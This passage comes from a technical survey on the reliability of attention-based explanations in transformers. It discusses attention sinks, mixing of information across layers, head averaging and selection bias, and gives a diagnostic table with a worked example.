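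In a language model that Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, trained themselves, the first token received 46.7 percent of the attention on average across layers and 83 percent in layer 21. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, counted the heads that gave the first token an average weight above 0.8. In the Llama 3.1 family, these were 46 percent of the heads in the 8B model, 73 percent in the 70B model and 78 percent in the 405B model. (The paper's introduction describes the last figure as a share of attention, but its formula gives a share of heads.)

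When the first token is an attention sink that takes most of the weight, relevance mass and pointing game scores fall sharply, but a rank correlation over 200 tokens hardly changes because only one token is out of place.

Sinks let a head do nothing, and the separator token seems to serve this purpose in BERT. Barbero and colleagues examined a head in Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe and to the start token otherwise. The start token had the shortest value vector and the apostrophe the longest. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves that a one-layer softmax model must form a sink to solve an artificial task that requires it to act after a trigger and do nothing elsewhere. A version with ReLU in place of softmax solves the task without a sink.

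Barbero and colleagues argue that an attention head's ability to do nothing is useful because repeated attention makes the vectors at different positions too similar. When they changed "greatest" to "best" in a prompt for Gemma 7B, the change spread much further to other positions if the start token was missing. Small models they trained on 128-token texts formed almost no attention sinks, and models trained on longer texts formed more.

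Sinks also depend on the prompt. In *Before Attention Sinks Form*, Yang and Song (2026) looked for the first layer in which at least half of the heads give the first position an average weight above 0.3. In Qwen3, this was layer 3 for 10 prompts and layer 7 for 40, so a heat map from layer 5 would show attention after the sink forms on some prompts and before it forms on others. Artificial inputs can remove sinks altogether. In *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026), none of five models had a first-token sink on a text that repeated one word. Inserting one different word produced one in 68 to 80 percent of the heads in Llama 2 7B but in almost none of those in Pythia 1B.

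Results also depend on the prompt format. Barbero and colleagues trained a small model with the start token always first, then left it out at test time. The share of sink heads fell from 91 percent to almost zero, and the model's prediction error rose from 2.69 to 7.56. An experimenter who forgets the start token may therefore be explaining a model that no longer works properly.

Newer designs reduce attention sinks without always removing them. Qiu and colleagues added a gate that multiplies each head's output by learned numbers between 0 and 1, which cut the first token's share of attention from 46.7 to 4.8 percent. With this gate, a head can have a sharp attention pattern while the gate nearly zeroes its output, so norm-weighted attention has to include the gate. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that with a separate learned sink, like the one in GPT-OSS, the first token still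 kept much of its weight in several heads.

One way to check for a sink is to compare the first token's weight with the length of its value vector, relative to the other tokens in the same head. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) used value lengths to separate two kinds of sink that look the same in a heat map. In DINOv2-G, an image model, some sinks had value vectors less than 0.2 times the usual length, and setting these to zero changed little. Others, mostly in deeper layers, had value vectors of ordinary length and added nearly the same vector at every position. Removing that contribution changed the model's final vectors. A short value vector is therefore good evidence that the weight has little effect, but a long one is inconclusive.

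In left-to-right models, the first token can't receive information from later words, so its value vector is the same for "The keys to the cabinet" and "The key to the cabinet". Whatever its length, that vector carries no information about whether the subject is plural. On such tasks, the experimenter can drop the first token from both rankings and see whether they agree more closely. This would also test whether sinks explain part of the reversal on subject-verb agreement sentences, where ALTI-Logit was best on GPT-2 and AttnLRP was best on Llama.

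Ordinary tokens can also receive weight that has no effect, especially in long texts. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) prove that transformer heads share this problem with the single-layer classifiers whenever a text has more tokens than the head's value vectors have dimensions. BERT's heads have 64 dimensions, so a text of 512 tokens leaves at least 512 − 64 − 1 = 447 independent ways to change a row of weights without any effect. Brunner and colleagues subtract the part that has no effect and call the rest effective attention. Effective attention correlated less with the raw weights as texts got longer, and it lacked their peak on BERT's separator token in the middle layers. This may be one reason why attention looks worse on full reviews than on single sentences.

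### Mixing across layers

Brunner and colleagues measured how much the vector at each position in BERT depends on that position's own input token, and how this changes with depth. They used 408 texts averaging 58 tokens. For each position, they computed how strongly the vector responds to a small change in each input embedding, then calculated the share of the total response due to the position's own token.

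| After layer | Own token's median share | Positions where another token contributes more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6% | 0% |
| 6 | 14.4% | 18% |
| 12 | 10.7% | 30% |

Other tokens account for almost nine tenths of the total at the end, but a position's own token still stands out, because an even split over 58 tokens would give each one 1.7 percent.

These shares suggest that rollout's fixed mixture of attention and identity matrix understates mixing in the lower layers and overstates it in the upper layers. If the weights were even over 58 tokens, rollout would give a position's own token a share of 51 percent after layer 1, 3 percent after layer 6 and 2 percent after layer 12. This comparison is rough because real heads don't have even weights and a gradient share is only one way to measure mixing.

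A token can lose most of its share and still be identifiable. Brunner and colleagues identified 93 percent of tokens from BERT's last layer, using a learned linear map and a search among the tokens of the same text. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, recovered up to 97.5 percent of 10-token prompts exactly from GPT-2's last layer. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that different prompts almost surely give left-to-right models different internal vectors.

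These results don't make attention heat maps from late layers more reliable as explanations. Recovering a token from a later vector shows that some trace of it survives, but not how much it affects what later layers do. If the vector at the last position differs for every possible prompt, it carries traces of the whole text, so an attention weight on that position could reflect any part of the text.

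*From Tokens to Words* (2024) reports that when a word is split into several tokens, a language model's vector at the last token comes to resemble the vector of the whole word. At layer 15, the vocabulary entry closest to that vector was the original word in more than 80 percent of cases. A benchmark that marks only the first token as the correct answer would count a weight on the last token as an error.

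How much information survives also depends on the model's training task. *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* (2019) finds that models trained to predict words lose more information about a token's position with depth than translation models do. Late-layer attention weights may therefore be easier to interpret in a translation encoder.

Tracing attention scores back to the input can show whether they differ from the reference because information mixes between tokens. The score is computed twice at every layer, once from that layer's weights alone and once combined with the layers below, and both are compared with the reference. If the raw weights agree with the reference only in the first layers and the traced scores agree throughout, mixing is the likely cause. ALTI is useful here because, unlike rollout, it doesn't use a fixed mixture of attention and the residual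 connection. In left-to-right models, rollout also needs a correction for its bias towards early tokens.

### One pattern for rival outputs

The attention weights at the last position of "The keys to the cabinet" are the same whether we are explaining "are" or "is", as they were for rival translations. This matters little when all the words support one answer, but it matters more when some support another.

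Abnar and Zuidema masked the pronoun in "The author talked to Sara about [his/her] book" and compared BERT's probabilities for the two pronouns with the attention scores of "author" and "Sara". Attention rollout and attention flow agreed with BERT's preference, but the last layer's raw attention weights did not. In a second sentence, "Mary convinced John of [his/her] love", only flow agreed. The attention scores are the same for both pronouns, so the comparison depends on the reader knowing which name goes with which pronoun.

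The experimenter can check this by scoring the inputs for two candidate outputs and correlating the two sets of scores. In the one-head example, the rank correlation between the scores for "positive" and "review" is 1 for raw weights and for norm-weighted attention, and −0.95 for attention multiplied by its gradient. The experimenter also needs to compare the reference scores this way. If they also barely change between the two candidates, something else causes the disagreement.

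### Averaging heads and choosing heads

Averaging attention weights across heads can hide a specialised head in one model but not in another. Suppose one head in a layer gives the deciding word a weight of 0.9, each of the other heads gives it 0.01, and every head gives an irrelevant word 0.04. In GPT-2 small, with 12 heads per layer, the deciding word averages 0.084 and ranks first. In Llama 3.1 8B, with 32 heads per layer, it averages 0.038 and ranks below the irrelevant word.

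When attention is averaged over heads, much of the average comes from heads that mostly attend to sinks. In DINOv2-L, Fesser and colleagues found that some heads formed sinks on nearly 80 percent of images and others never did. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, scored the heads of Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B by their average weight on the start token. Removing a single high-scoring head barely changed accuracy on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams, while some low-scoring heads did matter. The high-scoring heads were concentrated in the deeper layers of all three models. Llama also had some in its early layers, where removing a head sometimes lowered accuracy.

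Attention heads that seem unimportant individually can still matter together. When Sok and colleagues used these scores to prune Llama 3.1 8B by 25 percent, average accuracy on multiple-choice tests fell only from 0.673 to 0.631, but perplexity on Wikipedia text, a measure of prediction error, rose from 7.7 to 20.6. Self-repair, in which other parts of the model compensate for a removed head, may hide the effect of single removals.

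Choosing the best head instead of averaging over heads can make a model with more heads look better by chance. Suppose every head has a 25 percent chance of finding the deciding word in a sentence by luck, independently of the others. On 100 test sentences, the best head will score around 39 percent in a model with 1,024 heads and around 36 percent in a model with 144. With 1,000 sentences, the best of the 1,024 would score only about 29 percent.

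Researchers can remove this advantage by choosing the layer, the head and the number of heads on one half of the data and reporting the score on the other half. Splitting by document or sentence template keeps near-copies from ending up in both halves. The difference between the scores on the two halves shows how much the selection inflated the first score. Learned head weights need the same split, plus a test on a new kind of prompt.

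### Paths outside attention

An earlier word can affect the prediction only through an attention head, but attention patterns don't show what happens to the information afterwards in the residual stream and feed-forward blocks. The last token can affect the prediction without attention, because its vector is already at the position where the model makes the prediction. For example, a model can predict "York" after "New" from that vector alone.

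Attention's contribution also changes with depth. Sok and colleagues note that in deep layers each block adds little to what the residual stream already holds, so deleting a whole block harms the model little more than deleting its attention part alone. A heat map from a late layer may therefore accurately show a step that has little effect on the output. The feed-forward blocks also help produce the attention sinks. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) traces the sinks to a few early blocks that make certain vectors extremely large. Normalisation then makes these vectors and their keys almost identical on every prompt.

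These paths can be tested by running "The key to the cabinet" with every head's attention pattern fixed to the one it had on "The keys to the cabinet". Suppose the logit difference is normally 4 for "The keys" and −6 for "The key", and the run with frozen patterns gives −5. Changing the text has then moved the answer nine tenths of the way from 4 to −6 with no change in the attention weights, so most of the difference between the prompts travels through the value vectors, the residual stream and the feed-forward blocks. Patching the attention and feed-forward outputs separately, layer by layer, shows where the answer changes. The frozen run combines patterns and text that never occur together, so a surprising result should be confirmed with ordinary patching.

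### From symptom to check

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The first token or a punctuation mark tops most heat maps | attention sink | compare its weight with its value length, then rank without it |
| Agreement with the reference falls as texts get longer | weights without effect, or redundant words | use effective attention, and delete words in groups |
| First-layer weights agree with the reference and later ones don't | mixing across layers | trace the scores back to the input |
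| The score highlights a word that supports the wrong answer | the score doesn't depend on the output | explain both candidate outputs |
| Single heads find the known answer but the average doesn't | averaging over heads | score heads separately, with a held-out split |
| The best head fails on new prompts | selection on the test data | repeat the selection on a held-out split |
| Two prompts have the same pattern but different answers | value vectors, residual stream or feed-forward blocks | freeze the patterns, then patch each block |
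| Blocking a highlighted token changes nothing | self-repair, or a sink | block several tokens together |
| Every method misses the known answer | the model doesn't use that evidence | swap the word and see whether the output changes |

### A worked diagnosis

Abnar and Zuidema's agreement model is an example of how to apply the table. Its last layer's raw attention weights had a rank correlation of only 0.29 with blank-out. The model does seem to use the subject's number, since changing it could flip the answer.

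An attention sink is unlikely to be the cause, because it would show up as one dominant token, and in the paper's examples the weights above layer 3 are almost uniform. Uniform weights make the ranking unstable, because small accidental differences decide the order. This fits the large spread between sentences, a standard deviation of 0.39 around an average of 0.29.

Mixing between tokens fits the results better. Raw attention weights agree with blank-out scores in layer 1 but hardly at all in layer 2, and using rollout to trace the last layer's weights back to the input raises the correlation to 0.71. Part of that gain may come from the classification token, and repeating the calculation without it would test this.

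Two other causes could explain why rollout reaches only 0.71. First, it gave high scores to both the subject "article" and the attractor "systems", which favour opposite answers. If the blank-out scores keep their signs, they would put these two words at opposite ends of the ranking. Second, Abnar and Zuidema averaged over the eight heads in each layer "for simplicity". Scoring all 48 heads on half of the 2,000 sentences, then testing the best one on the other half, would show whether any single head does better than the average.

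The same explanation doesn't hold for the sentiment classifier. Tracing attention back to the input helped a lot on the agreement task, but here it raised the last layer's correlation with the gradient by at most 0.05. With 100 sentences and a standard deviation of about 0.2, each average has a standard error of about 0.02, so the gain may be partly due to chance. The low correlation may instead come from the reference, because the sentiment test used only gradients. Planting a known clue in the input could distinguish the two explanations. If only the gradient finds the clue, the fault lies with rollout. If only rollout finds it, the low correlation would not be evidence against attention.
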